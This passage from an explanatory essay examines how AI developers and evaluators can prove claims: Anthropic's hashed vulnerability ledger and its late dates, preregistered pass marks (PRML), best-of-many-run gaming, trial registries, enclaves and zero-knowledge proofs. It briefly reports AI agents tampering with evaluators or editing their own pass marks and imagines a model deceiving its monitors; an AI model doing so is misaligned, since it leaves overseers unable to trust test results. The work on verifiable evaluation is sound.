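The attacker would also need the identifier, which stays secret until the reveal. Identifiers end in eight characters, apparently drawn from a set of 32 letters and digits. If Anthropic picks them at random, there are 32^8, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities, far fewer than for a 256-bit salt. At a billion guesses a second, somebody who knew everything else in the file could try them all in about 18 minutes.

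In practice nobody would know everything else, at least for a full report. The preimage for the Botan flaw includes a long email to the library's maintainer, which no attacker is going to guess. The shortest files have less protection. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) concerns OpenSC, a program for using smart cards, and its preimage contains a one-sentence description and five null fields. Even so, an attacker who could write that sentence would already know where the flaw was.

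The missing salt is therefore a small risk, though adding one would have taken almost no effort. One advantage of omitting it is that anyone with the preimage can open the commitment, because Anthropic has no salt to lose or pretend to lose.

### What the opened files contain

Opening a commitment proves only what the committed file contains, which can be much less than readers expect. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* (2026) displays a detailed report on a flaw in a file-sharing server built into Linux, including an explanation of the programming error and a history of the fix. The heading above the report describes the analysis as sealed when Anthropic approved it.

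The hash doesn't cover any of that. In the opened preimage, the description, location, technical details and steps to reproduce are all null. The file contains only an identifier, some dates, the project "linux", the severity "high" and the title "nsfd one". The title looks like a misspelling of nfsd, a different file-sharing server from the one in the report. The file is close to the empty ones mentioned in the footnote, and Anthropic could have attached almost any serious Linux flaw to its hash.

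Anthropic has revealed some findings without publishing their preimages. *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes a critical flaw in the wolfSSL encryption library that let attackers forge certificates. The card dates the reveal to 2 June, but on 1 December Anthropic was still withholding the preimage because it mentioned other findings that were not yet public. Without the preimage, readers can't check that Anthropic's hash matches its report.

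With a Merkle tree of salted fields, Anthropic could have opened the title, location and description and kept the one sensitive passage sealed.

### The dates

At the launch in May, Anthropic wrote that the hashes would let people prove that a finding existed and when it was committed, without seeing its content. By November it had dropped the claim about dates. Anthropic now says that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash.

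The opened preimages show how large the gap can be, because each contains the time when Anthropic created the record. Besides the cards already mentioned, three are useful here: Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) and two more on Linux, *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC · torvalds/linux* (2026) and *ANT-2026-CM0TCREP · torvalds/linux* (2026). The two Linux flaws are in parts of the system called futex and epoll. Anthropic gave these commitment dates in Pacific Time:

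| Finding | Anthropic told the maintainers | Patch released | Stated commitment date | Record created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, file sharing | 16 February | 4 March | 8 May | 29 March |
| OpenSC | 3 March | 29 March | 9 April | 29 March |
| Linux, futex | 23 March | 11 April | 24 March | 14 May |
| Botan | 27 March | 6 April | 28 March | 14 May |
| Linux, epoll | 29 March | 11 April | 29 March | 14 May |

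The Botan file includes a creation time of 14 May, so Anthropic can't have computed its hash on 28 March, 47 days earlier. The gap is 51 days for the futex flaw and 46 for the epoll flaw. Anthropic created all three records within nine seconds of each other, eight days before the ledger went public, so it was probably importing older reports in bulk.

For the futex flaw, the stated commitment time matches to the minute the "discovery" time in the preimage. That discovery time is a day later than the date Anthropic told the maintainers. Most likely, somebody logged the report on 24 March and the software later reused that time for both fields.

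None of this suggests that Anthropic invented its findings. According to its own timelines, it told the maintainers about all five flaws before the patches came out, and the maintainers could confirm that from their email. But the hashes add almost nothing to that evidence, because they came too late. For the first two findings in the table, even the stated commitment date is later than the patch. For the other three, Anthropic made the hash more than a month after the patch.

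Later entries should provide stronger evidence. On 2 November the ledger included several hashes with a commitment date of 31 October, for flaws that Anthropic had reported but not yet revealed. Anyone who saved the page that day can show that those hashes existed by then, without relying on Anthropic's own records. If Anthropic reveals the matching reports in 2027, the saved page will prove that it had them by 2 November.

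An outsider can therefore establish a date only from a copy outside Anthropic's control. Coopersmith's message is good evidence that the ledger had about 1,600 entries on 23 May, but it doesn't include the hashes. A web archive's copy of the full ledger would date every hash in it. With each dated version of the page, Anthropic also publishes a checksum, which is a hash of the data behind the page. Anyone who kept the checksum could later detect changes to that data.

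A single timestamp on the ledger's data file would prove that all 7,349 entries existed by that date. Anthropic could get one from an outside authority with every update, at almost no cost, and so could any reader who downloads the file.

### What VulnCheck found

Garrity's company, VulnCheck, has examined the ledger more persistently than any other outsider. It sells data on software flaws, so it benefits when free lists look unreliable, but readers could check most of Garrity's figures against Anthropic's pages.

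In his June article, Garrity counted 27 fixed findings in the ledger and no additions in nearly three weeks, although Anthropic was reporting 88 published advisories. The ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and the only one with a catalogue number that Anthropic had named when it announced the model. It listed catalogue numbers for only 14 of the 27 fixed findings, although all 27 had them. Ten unrevealed findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline, and another 168 were due to reach it within a month.

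The ledger then had a large update, which seems to be the one Anthropic dates to 26 August. Soon afterwards, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, sorted its 2,736 entries by status:

| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no fix shown | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Anthropic's headline figure at the time was 421 patched flaws, more than twice the 202 in the ledger. Its separate list of CVE numbers had 70 entries, while the main ledger had 82. For GitHub advisories, another kind of public notice, the figures were 49 and 77. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the data and that people hadn't reviewed it enough.

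Part of the difference may come from the design. Under the policy Garrity described in June, Anthropic generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, so it could count a flaw as patched while its entry was still sealed. Anthropic gives a similar reason for the CVE numbers missing from its lists, but that doesn't explain why the main ledger showed more of these numbers than the list devoted to them.

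Garrity also counted 18 revealed findings that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He blames the backlog, because somebody else may find and fix a flaw while Anthropic waits to report it, as happened with OpenSSL. The ledger's stated commitment dates can't show whether Anthropic had found these flaws before the patches came out.

Garrity's argument from the withdrawn entries is weaker. He notes that withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumber fixed ones, and he doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings checked by outside firms were real. But Anthropic withdraws entries for several reasons besides error. The 91.4% covers only the findings those firms reviewed, and it counts bugs as real even if they were already known or the maintainers wouldn't fix them. Still, Garrity has some reason for doubt. He cites Daniel Stenberg of the curl project, who received five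 findings from the model and confirmed one as a vulnerability, while three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

The ledger is more useful for checking the model's judgement of severity. Each preimage fixes the model's rating at the time of the hash, and the card has to show any later revision by the security firm beside the original. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic can't now lower the sealed ratings to make the model look better calibrated.

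He also objected to the reveal dates. The Botan card gives 2 June as its public reveal date, but a week later Garrity reported that the ledger hadn't changed since its launch. The futex and epoll cards give 17 August, before the late-August update. These dates seem to record decisions inside Anthropic, and the reveals may have become public later.

### Anthropic's corrections

Anthropic has since added the missing FreeBSD flaw to the list. It says it has also moved its dates from Pacific Time to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which makes some of them a day later. For example, the commitment for the epoll flaw was made at 17:04 on 29 March in California, which is just after midnight on 30 March in UTC. Anthropic also changed the label "Reported to tracker" to "Discovered or logged", a more candid description of what the company knows.

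Three of the headline totals were lower in November than in October, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers. Anthropic said it had stopped counting many duplicates it found among its own findings, along with some withdrawn findings. The ledger still has the hashes of these findings, so outsiders can see that the program once included them. With an ordinary statistics page, the only evidence of them would have been the old totals.

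The openings should also come sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the usual wait from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies only to flaws Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic can still extend the deadlines, and it has missed them before. It reported a flaw to OpenSC's maintainers on 3 March and they released a patch that month, but Anthropic dates the reveal to 17 August, more than five months after its report.

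### Flaws in other people's software

The sealed documents describe weaknesses in Linux, Botan and other software that Anthropic didn't write. They are safety findings in the broad sense, and together they also support the claim that the model is unusually good at hacking. But Anthropic published that claim and sealed only the supporting details.

Anthropic also published other findings about Mythos Preview openly. On the day it published the first hashes, it released the *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger that the model might act against its developers' intentions. Both have dated lists of corrections. The day after publishing the *System Card*, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model. Three days after publishing the *Alignment Risk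 Update*, it clarified that its testers had attacked only one key part of a monitoring system. Anyone who had saved the original files could check these changes without a hash.

No AI laboratory appears to have published a commitment to an undisclosed safety finding about its own model. Technical difficulty is a weak excuse, because Anthropic has shown that a company can run a large ledger of sealed findings.

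Such a ledger would need more reliable dates than this one has. When Anthropic reports a flaw in Linux, the maintainers receive an email and later publish a patch, and both help show when Anthropic knew about the flaw. If Anthropic discovered that its own model could deceive its monitors, it might not report the finding to anyone outside the company or publish a fix. Outsiders might then have only the hash as evidence, and a date supplied by Anthropic itself would not prove when it made the discovery.

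## Can a record show that the pass mark came before the result?

Readers learn little from a pass unless the pass mark came before the score, because every score passes under some mark. Suppose a laboratory has promised to release its model only if the model completes few enough of the evaluator's hazardous tasks, and the model scores 37 out of 100. If the laboratory decides what "few enough" means after it sees the score, it can set the mark at 40 and announce a pass.

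A narrow miss suggests that the pass mark came before the result, because nobody choosing a mark afterwards would pick one that the result just missed. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) studied whether small AI systems learn better when each part sees only some of the information. An earlier experiment in the series had formally failed because its median accuracy on three-step problems was 0.6988, which was 0.0012 below the 0.70 that the plan required.

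Preregistration means recording a test's plan and decision rule before anyone knows the result. A timestamp on the plan doesn't prove that the result came later. A tester could run the test on Monday, write a plan that fits the result on Tuesday, timestamp it, and claim to have run the test on Wednesday. To rule this out, the tester needs evidence that the test ran after the timestamp, such as the unpredictable NIST number that Panossian built into the study described earlier.

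### PRML

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open format for recording a pass mark before a test. In *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, PRML's author, sk8ordie84, describes trying to reproduce a model's published score of 67% on a coding test and getting 54%. The published documents didn't give the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, or show whether 67% was the best of several runs.

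A PRML manifest is a short text file with nine required fields. For the evaluator's test it might look like this:

```
version: "prml/0.1"
claim_id: (a unique identifier)
created_at: "2026-03-02T12:00:00Z"
metric: "hazardous_tasks_completed"
comparator: "<="
threshold: 30
dataset: (name and SHA-256 hash of the task file)
seed: 42
producer: "evaluator.example"
```

The comparator and threshold together mean that the model passes if it completes at most 30 tasks. The seed is a starting number for the software's random choices. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

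1. The software puts the file into a canonical format and computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. A timestamp authority stamps the hash, and the evaluator can also enter it in the Rekor log.
3. The evaluator runs the test.
4. Anyone with the manifest recomputes the hash and compares the reported score with the mark. The software answers PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED.

An example on PyPI, the main online catalogue of Python software, has a pass mark of 0.85 and a score of 0.934, which gives PASS. If someone then lowers the mark in the file to 0.80, the result changes to TAMPERED, even though 0.934 would pass either way. This could also catch an AI agent that edits its own pass mark. In a funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, PRML's author cites research in which agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of the episodes. To correct an honest mistake in a manifest, a tester writes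 a new one that contains the old one's hash, so both remain on record.

In October 2026 the author used PRML for a test of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-generated text. The author timestamped six pass marks on 11 October, before the main run, and later reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them and 4 did not.

The author's statements about what PRML proves have become more careful. On Manifund, the author writes that PRML doesn't prove a result correct but "proves the bar was locked first." In the newer description on PyPI, the author concedes that a receipt doesn't show that the run happened after the timestamp, that the reported result is true, or that the pass mark was sensible. The newer version is right. In the example, the person checking types in the score, so the software would also return PASS for an invented one. The author wants to spend $13,000 of a planned $30,000 on linking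 each manifest to evidence from the run.

The nine fields also omit the model, the prompt and the temperature, although optional fields can identify the model. A tester could therefore lock one manifest, try three temperatures and report the best score, which is one way the author suspected the 67% might have been obtained.

The answers a test permits can matter more than its pass mark. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had a language model play a text adventure and declare at the end whether its quest was complete or impossible. The model made one of these two declarations in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder added a third option, that the model couldn't yet tell, it made one of the original two in only 7 of 40 games on the same four game worlds. A plan that fixed the pass mark but not the list of permitted answers would have left room to change the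 result by changing the list.

Bronder also tried to prove that the plan came before the run. The rules for the second series entered the project's version history at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July, and the main run started 18 seconds later. The software logged which version of the project's files it was using and that nobody had changed them since. Bronder argues that faking this order would mean fabricating hours of test records. That seems too strong, because someone could run the test, rewrite the rules, backdate them and change the version named in the log, unless an outsider already had a copy of that log. Bronder reports that the evidence for the first series is weaker, because its rules date from partway through its run, though before Bronder read any results. The next series will use outside timestamps.

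### Is a contract enough?

A firm that tests AI systems for clients raised the best objection PRML's author has heard, which is that the firm's managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing begins. When a client and an outside firm both hold a copy of the plan, neither can quietly change it, and their emails show when they agreed on it. A timestamp helps only people who trust neither side, such as a regulator who suspects that the two rewrote the plan together.

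The objection is much weaker when a company tests its own model, because there may be no copy of the plan outside the company. In such cases, outsiders also have the most reason to ask when the company chose the pass mark.

The author has set a test for whether anyone needs PRML. If by 1 February 2027 nobody has made a receipt a condition for accepting an evaluation, paid for work that uses PRML, or built the format into a testing framework, the author will stop developing it and only maintain it. The project page previously gave a date of 1 December 2026 and a narrower criterion. The author corrected it on 29 August, explaining that both changes were already in an internal record and that a project about fixing criteria in advance should announce changes to its own. The correction was honest, but readers have to take the author's word for when the criteria changed, which a PRML receipt could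 have shown.

PRML also needs outside review. Its PyPI page describes its four implementations, in different programming languages, as independent. But the author says in *independent cryptographic review of prml*, on Manifund, that one person wrote all four, and asks for $6,000 to pay an outsider to try to break the system. The author expects that PRML might still have only one user after a successful review.

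### How often do testers record the mark first?

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered published information on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI). Their format has a field for a preregistration link, and they found it empty for all 635.

Some tests may be preregistered even when the collection has no link to a plan. Their software fills most of the fields from existing documents, whose writers had no reason to include such a link, and a private plan has no link. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has said that it preregisters tests. But an outsider who wants to compare a benchmark's results with an earlier plan will almost never find the plan this way. Often the outsider couldn't repeat the test either, because 96.5% of the results in the collection lacked at least one basic setting.

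PRML's author read all 29 case studies from 2025 and 2026 in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme for testing AI applications. The programme asks participants in writing to publish their pass marks, but the author could work out the rule for telling a good result from a bad one in only 3 case studies, and only one gave a number. The author has an interest in finding such a gap, but published a judgement on each document so that others can dispute it. Those 3 case studies may show only what the rule was, not when somebody chose it.

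Official guidance is becoming more demanding. In January 2026, NIST published a draft on benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. The draft first covers defining the test's objectives and choosing benchmarks, then running the tests and reporting the results. According to PRML's author, it explicitly compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

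*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a more detailed protocol with six phases. In the first three, the tester sets goals, designs the test and its analysis, and writes a project plan. The tester then submits all of this, publicly or privately, to a repository that records the date. At the end, the tester completes the registration with a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

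Carro and colleagues also suggest a non-cryptographic way to catch people who register a test they have already run. If reviewers can require changes to the plan, even minor ones, a tester who has already finished can't make them without running the test again. Like Panossian's random number, the reviewers' request works because the tester can't predict it. The method also requires reviewers to read plans promptly, and it doesn't protect a private registration that nobody reads.

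The requirement to explain departures is useful because researchers rarely follow their plans exactly. Gracia, for example, had planned for a lawyer to review how an AI model had classified the severity of legal errors. Two other AI systems did the review instead, after seeing the original classifications. Gracia disclosed the change, but if he hadn't, anyone could still have found it by comparing the timestamped plan with the paper.

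### Testing a model that nobody can run yet

A tester can't see the results of a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) bases a protocol on this. Researchers work out their method on existing models, register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run it once on the first eligible model to be released. The protocol is meant to reduce p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one appears to show an effect. Researchers who use a language model to label their data can p-hack in minutes by rewording the prompt until the labels produce the effect they want.

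Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. In one task, models judged which of 100 scientific reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the right answer was presumably none. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on each model. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

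The plan was registered on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the last model before the registration, six failed on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, the next model would have stopped 17 of 23 hacks in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task.

Luck may explain much of the diary result. A model that guessed at random on each of the 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so the next model guessing at random would fail to reach it about 69% of the time. That is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues found. They put the threshold for statistical significance at 59%, and only 2 of the 44 hacks reached it. Much of the benefit in this task may therefore come from running the test again, whether or not the model is new. Waiting for a new model still ensures that the researcher can't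 have secretly done the run beforehand.

Outsiders can use this protocol with little delay, since the average wait for an eligible model was about two weeks. A laboratory can't use it in the same way on its own models, because the laboratory can run them for months before release. Neither can an evaluator with early access, unless it registers before it gets that access.

Marincat's main experiment shows what can go wrong when results become available early. Marincat deposited the plan with an outside archive and then trained sixty small systems. The plan was to evaluate them only after all sixty were finished, but the software evaluated each one as soon as it was done. Marincat therefore saw outcomes before the final verdict and before correcting an error in one of the plan's files, which listed 1,224 single-step test cases instead of 2,448.

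Marincat disclosed the early look and reports making no scientific change in response to the results. The look probably didn't matter here, because all twelve main comparisons passed, and the narrowest had a difference of 0.39 where the plan required 0.20. A similar lapse would have ruined the evidence from the earlier experiment, which missed its pass mark by 0.0012, even though the timestamps on the plan would have been just as valid.

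### Sealing the answers

Testers can also seal the correct answers. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, did this with the problem set *First Proof*. Its ten questions came from their unpublished research. They encrypted the proofs and promised to release the key on 13 February, about a week later. Until then, AI companies could try the questions without their models being able to find the answers online.

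On 13 February, before the mathematicians' answers were public, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, posted the SHA-256 hash of a PDF containing the company's attempts. He said that at least six of the ten were probably correct. OpenAI released the PDF once the answers were public, so anyone who trusts the date on Pachocki's post can check that OpenAI didn't correct its proofs against the official ones. After other mathematicians had examined the attempts, OpenAI concluded that one of the six was wrong.

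The hash couldn't show how much of the work the model had done. Pachocki said that for some problems people had chosen the best of a few attempts, and that the model had expanded some proofs after experts commented on them. He acknowledged that the method was far from ideal. OpenAI had timestamped its answers, but nobody had set rules in advance for how many attempts or how much help a model could have.

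The mathematicians' method requires someone to release a key, after which the questions can no longer serve as a secret test. Paul Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) proposed a way to keep the answers secret permanently for questions on subjects such as biological weapons. The testers publish each question with a hash of the correct answer, so anyone can hash a model's answer and check whether it matches. This works only for short answers with one exact wording, and the testers can't use a secret salt because everyone has to be able to check. A slow hash function hinders guessing, but it gives less protection against a more capable model, which needs fewer guesses.

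### The best of many runs

A laboratory can fix its pass mark honestly, timestamp it and still mislead everyone by running the test several times and reporting one run. Suppose the mark is at most 30 hazardous tasks out of 100, and the model has a 37% chance of completing each task on each run. A single run will then usually give a score between 32 and 42. If the laboratory keeps only the lowest score, this is what happens:

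| Number of runs | Typical lowest score | Chance that at least one run passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 9% |
| 3 | 33 | 24% |
| 10 | 30 | 60% |
| 27 | 27 | 92% |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. Real scores may vary less, because a model tends to succeed or fail at the same tasks each time, but they do vary. When Bronder repeated one fixed set-up ten times, the mix of verdicts was unstable in three of the four game worlds.

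The table goes up to 27 because Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the paper that described Meta's tests, reported that some companies could test many private variants on the site and publish only the scores they liked. To see how much scores varied by luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069.

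If 27 equally good variants each had a typical random error of 10 points, the top scorer would appear about 20 points better than it was. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Fresh votes on the winning variant after its release would gradually remove the effect of luck, but they wouldn't help if the company released a different version. The Llama 4 model that first ranked near the top was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

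PRML's fixed seed makes it harder to repeat a run under the same manifest, but a tester can still lock ten manifests with ten different seeds and show only the one that passed. PyPI's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* states that the format doesn't commit anyone to publishing every claim they register.

Statisticians deal with repeated attempts by counting them. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, apply this to AI agents that do research. They ask whether an agent needed its experiments to reach a result, or whether a similar agent could have got there without them. In one audit they gave 96 fresh agents the same starting information but no new measurements, and none of them reached the result. Allowing a 1% chance of error, they calculated an upper limit on the probability that another such agent would succeed:

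```
1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 0.0468, or about 4.7%
```

The 1% chance of being misled applies only if there was one audit. Someone who ran five and reported the most favourable would have up to a 4.9% chance of being misled by at least one. Ning and colleagues therefore set a total error allowance in advance, and every audit started uses up part of it, including audits that fail or are never finished. If an agent produces k candidates and submits the best, that counts as one attempt with k candidates.

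All of this depends on knowing how many audits were run. Ning and colleagues want an independent authority to hold the secret test data and anchor the records before each run, so that others could tell if a start record was missing. They ran their audits themselves, and none has a formal certificate.

### What happened when medicine registered its trials

Drug companies used to have the same freedom to leave out bad results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the published studies of 12 antidepressants with the US drug regulator's files. The regulator knew of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive. The companies published 37 of those 38. Of the 36 trials not judged positive, they published 3 as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and left 22 unpublished. As a result,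 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because the regulator had a list of them. A public registry gives everyone such a list. Before the first patient joins, the organisers enter the trial's purpose, its main outcome and its expected completion date. The entry remains even if no results appear, so anyone can ask what happened. Leading medical journals made registration effective in 2005 by refusing to publish trials that organisers hadn't registered in time. A US law of 2007 required the organisers of many trials to post results on the government's registry within a year of completion.

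Some evidence suggests that registration changed what trials report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US government-funded trials on heart disease. Of those published before 2000, when the registry opened, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later. Treatments and trial methods also changed over those years, so registration may not be the whole explanation.

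Compliance has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US law. About 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The regulator could fine late organisers more than $10,000 a day, but at that time had never fined anyone.

Registered plans also do little good if nobody compares them with the results. A team led by Ben Goldacre checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Reviewers and editors evidently hadn't looked up the original plans, though most were available.

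A registry of AI tests would face a harder problem than a registry of clinical trials, because AI tests are much easier to hide. A clinical trial needs patients, hospitals and an ethics committee, so many people know that it has started, whereas a laboratory can test its own model in an afternoon on its own computers. The evaluator could make secret runs more difficult by keeping its 100 tasks private and releasing a fresh selection only after the laboratory registers each run. The laboratory could still practise on similar tasks of its own.

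Such a registry could keep the details sealed. The public entry might give only the hash of the test plan, the date the laboratory began a dangerous-capability test, say 3 March, and the date the result is due, say 3 September. If the laboratory has not filed a result by then, even a sealed one, everyone can see that it is missing. Judging by clinical trials, about a third of the results might never be filed unless somebody enforces the deadline.

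## Can a sealed result be checked without opening it?

A valid hash and timestamp don't show that anyone gave the model the 100 tasks. Outsiders can't read the transcripts or repeat the test while the report is sealed, so the evaluator needs another way to show that the score of 37 came from testing a real model.

### Running the test in a protected processor

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, known as an enclave, that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor can also issue an attestation, which here means a signed statement of which program is running in the enclave. The evaluator and the laboratory could use one as follows:

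1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate, so that anyone can recognise the chip's signatures.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over to it. Together these hashes form the "measurement".
3. The chip signs the measurement along with a fresh random number from the evaluator.
4. Both sides compare the measurement with the value they expect. If it matches, the evaluator sends in the tasks and the laboratory sends in the model, over encrypted connections.
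5. The program hashes the tasks and the model, runs the test, and signs a record of both hashes, the settings and the score.

If even the score is sensitive, the program can record a hash of the full report instead. Outsiders then know that the sealed report came from that program, that model and those tasks, without learning the result.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran standard safety tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 in this way. Its scheme sends the signed results to a public registry. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. The record includes hashes of both the submitted application and the cleaned-up text given to the model, so an auditor can check whether anything changed in between.

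Bicakci stresses that attestation shows which program ran, not whether its verdict was good. If the evaluator's scoring software counts refusals as completed tasks, the chip will sign the inflated score. The chip will also sign the record of every run, so the laboratory can run the evaluation ten times and show only the result it likes. Anyone who extracts the secret from a chip can sign whatever they want, and the laboratory has the best opportunity to try this if the machine is in its own building.

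### Double Blind Evals

In November, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) reported in *Double Blind Evals* what they believe is the first use of enclaves to test one organisation's private model on another's secret questions. Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the cloud server, which had an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks. No model had been exposed to them, and they covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, judged the answers. The team also tested the model with Singapore's AI safety institute on private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

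Each side also had code it wanted to keep secret. Software from the nonprofit OpenMined lets a party hide parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side can approve code it hasn't fully read.

This didn't entirely work for Gemini. Google's software relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact version that ran because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation.

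Enclaves are supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In this test, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, so AVERI still had to trust Google on the points the enclave was meant to settle. Trask and colleagues list these weaknesses and plan to address them.

They report no scores. If they had, the hardware could have authenticated at most the model's answers, not the scores, because AVERI's staff did the judging. Their main aim was secrecy for both sides, and the test suggests that this takes little extra computing. They put the increase at less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. They call the model "frontier-class", which is too strong a term for a small model from 2025. Larger models will need enclaves that span many machines.

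### Proving a result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, it could show that the model with one hash, given the tasks with another, produces answers that score 37 under a public scoring program. Anyone could check the proof without trusting a chip or its owner, and without seeing the model or the tasks.

Roughly, the prover first lists every intermediate number in the calculation. Public equations connect these numbers, for example by requiring one entry to be the product of two others. The prover encodes the list with an error-correcting code, so that a small change to the list changes much of the coded version. It then commits to this coded version with a Merkle tree. A hash of that commitment determines the random weights used to combine all the equations into one, and the places the prover must open. Since the prover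 can't know the weights before fixing the numbers, a false equation will almost certainly make the combined equation false too. Random masking stops the opened places from revealing anything about the rest.

This used to be very slow for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system, to prove a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a much faster system and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic released this year. The lengths below are in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

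| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time | Hides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | one run | 388 seconds | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | a prompt and answer of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion parameters) | by default, the one token that follows a text of 1,024 | about 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | yes |

If each of the evaluator's 100 tasks took 4,096 tokens, Sable could prove all the answers in about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, for $6.40. Proving them would still take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. An AI agent that works on a task for hours produces far more than 4,096 tokens. The longest sequence Solberg proved had 16,384.

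Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

A more serious problem for safety evidence is that all three systems prove the behaviour of a simplified copy of the model. Laboratories normally run models with arithmetic whose rounding depends on details such as how many requests the computer handles at once. A proof needs a calculation that always gives the same answer, so these systems use whole-number arithmetic instead. Solberg's copy of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. One different token can change everything after it, so a proof that the copy completed 37 tasks wouldn't establish that the original would. The laboratory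 could solve this by serving the copy to its customers, as Solberg intends, but the quality would be somewhat lower.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to cover the model as companies actually run it by checking random samples of the calculation, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a company could falsify just under half of the calculation and still pass every time. Lowering the share that could be falsified to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and 6.6 times as much computing. Song reports that one proof took 450 seconds of computing for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

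*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a check that needs much less computation. The check opens a sampled path through the network and takes the verifier about 12 milliseconds, but the prover has to reveal the weights along that path.

A proof that the model gave certain answers establishes its score only if the proof also covers the grading. This is possible when a program does the grading, as with a multiple-choice test, but not when a biologist has to decide whether an answer would really help somebody make a pathogen.

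### Google's withheld circuits

The clearest case of proving a dangerous finding without releasing it comes from quantum computing. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a future quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin's signatures in about nine minutes. Earlier estimates called for nearly 20 times as many qubits.

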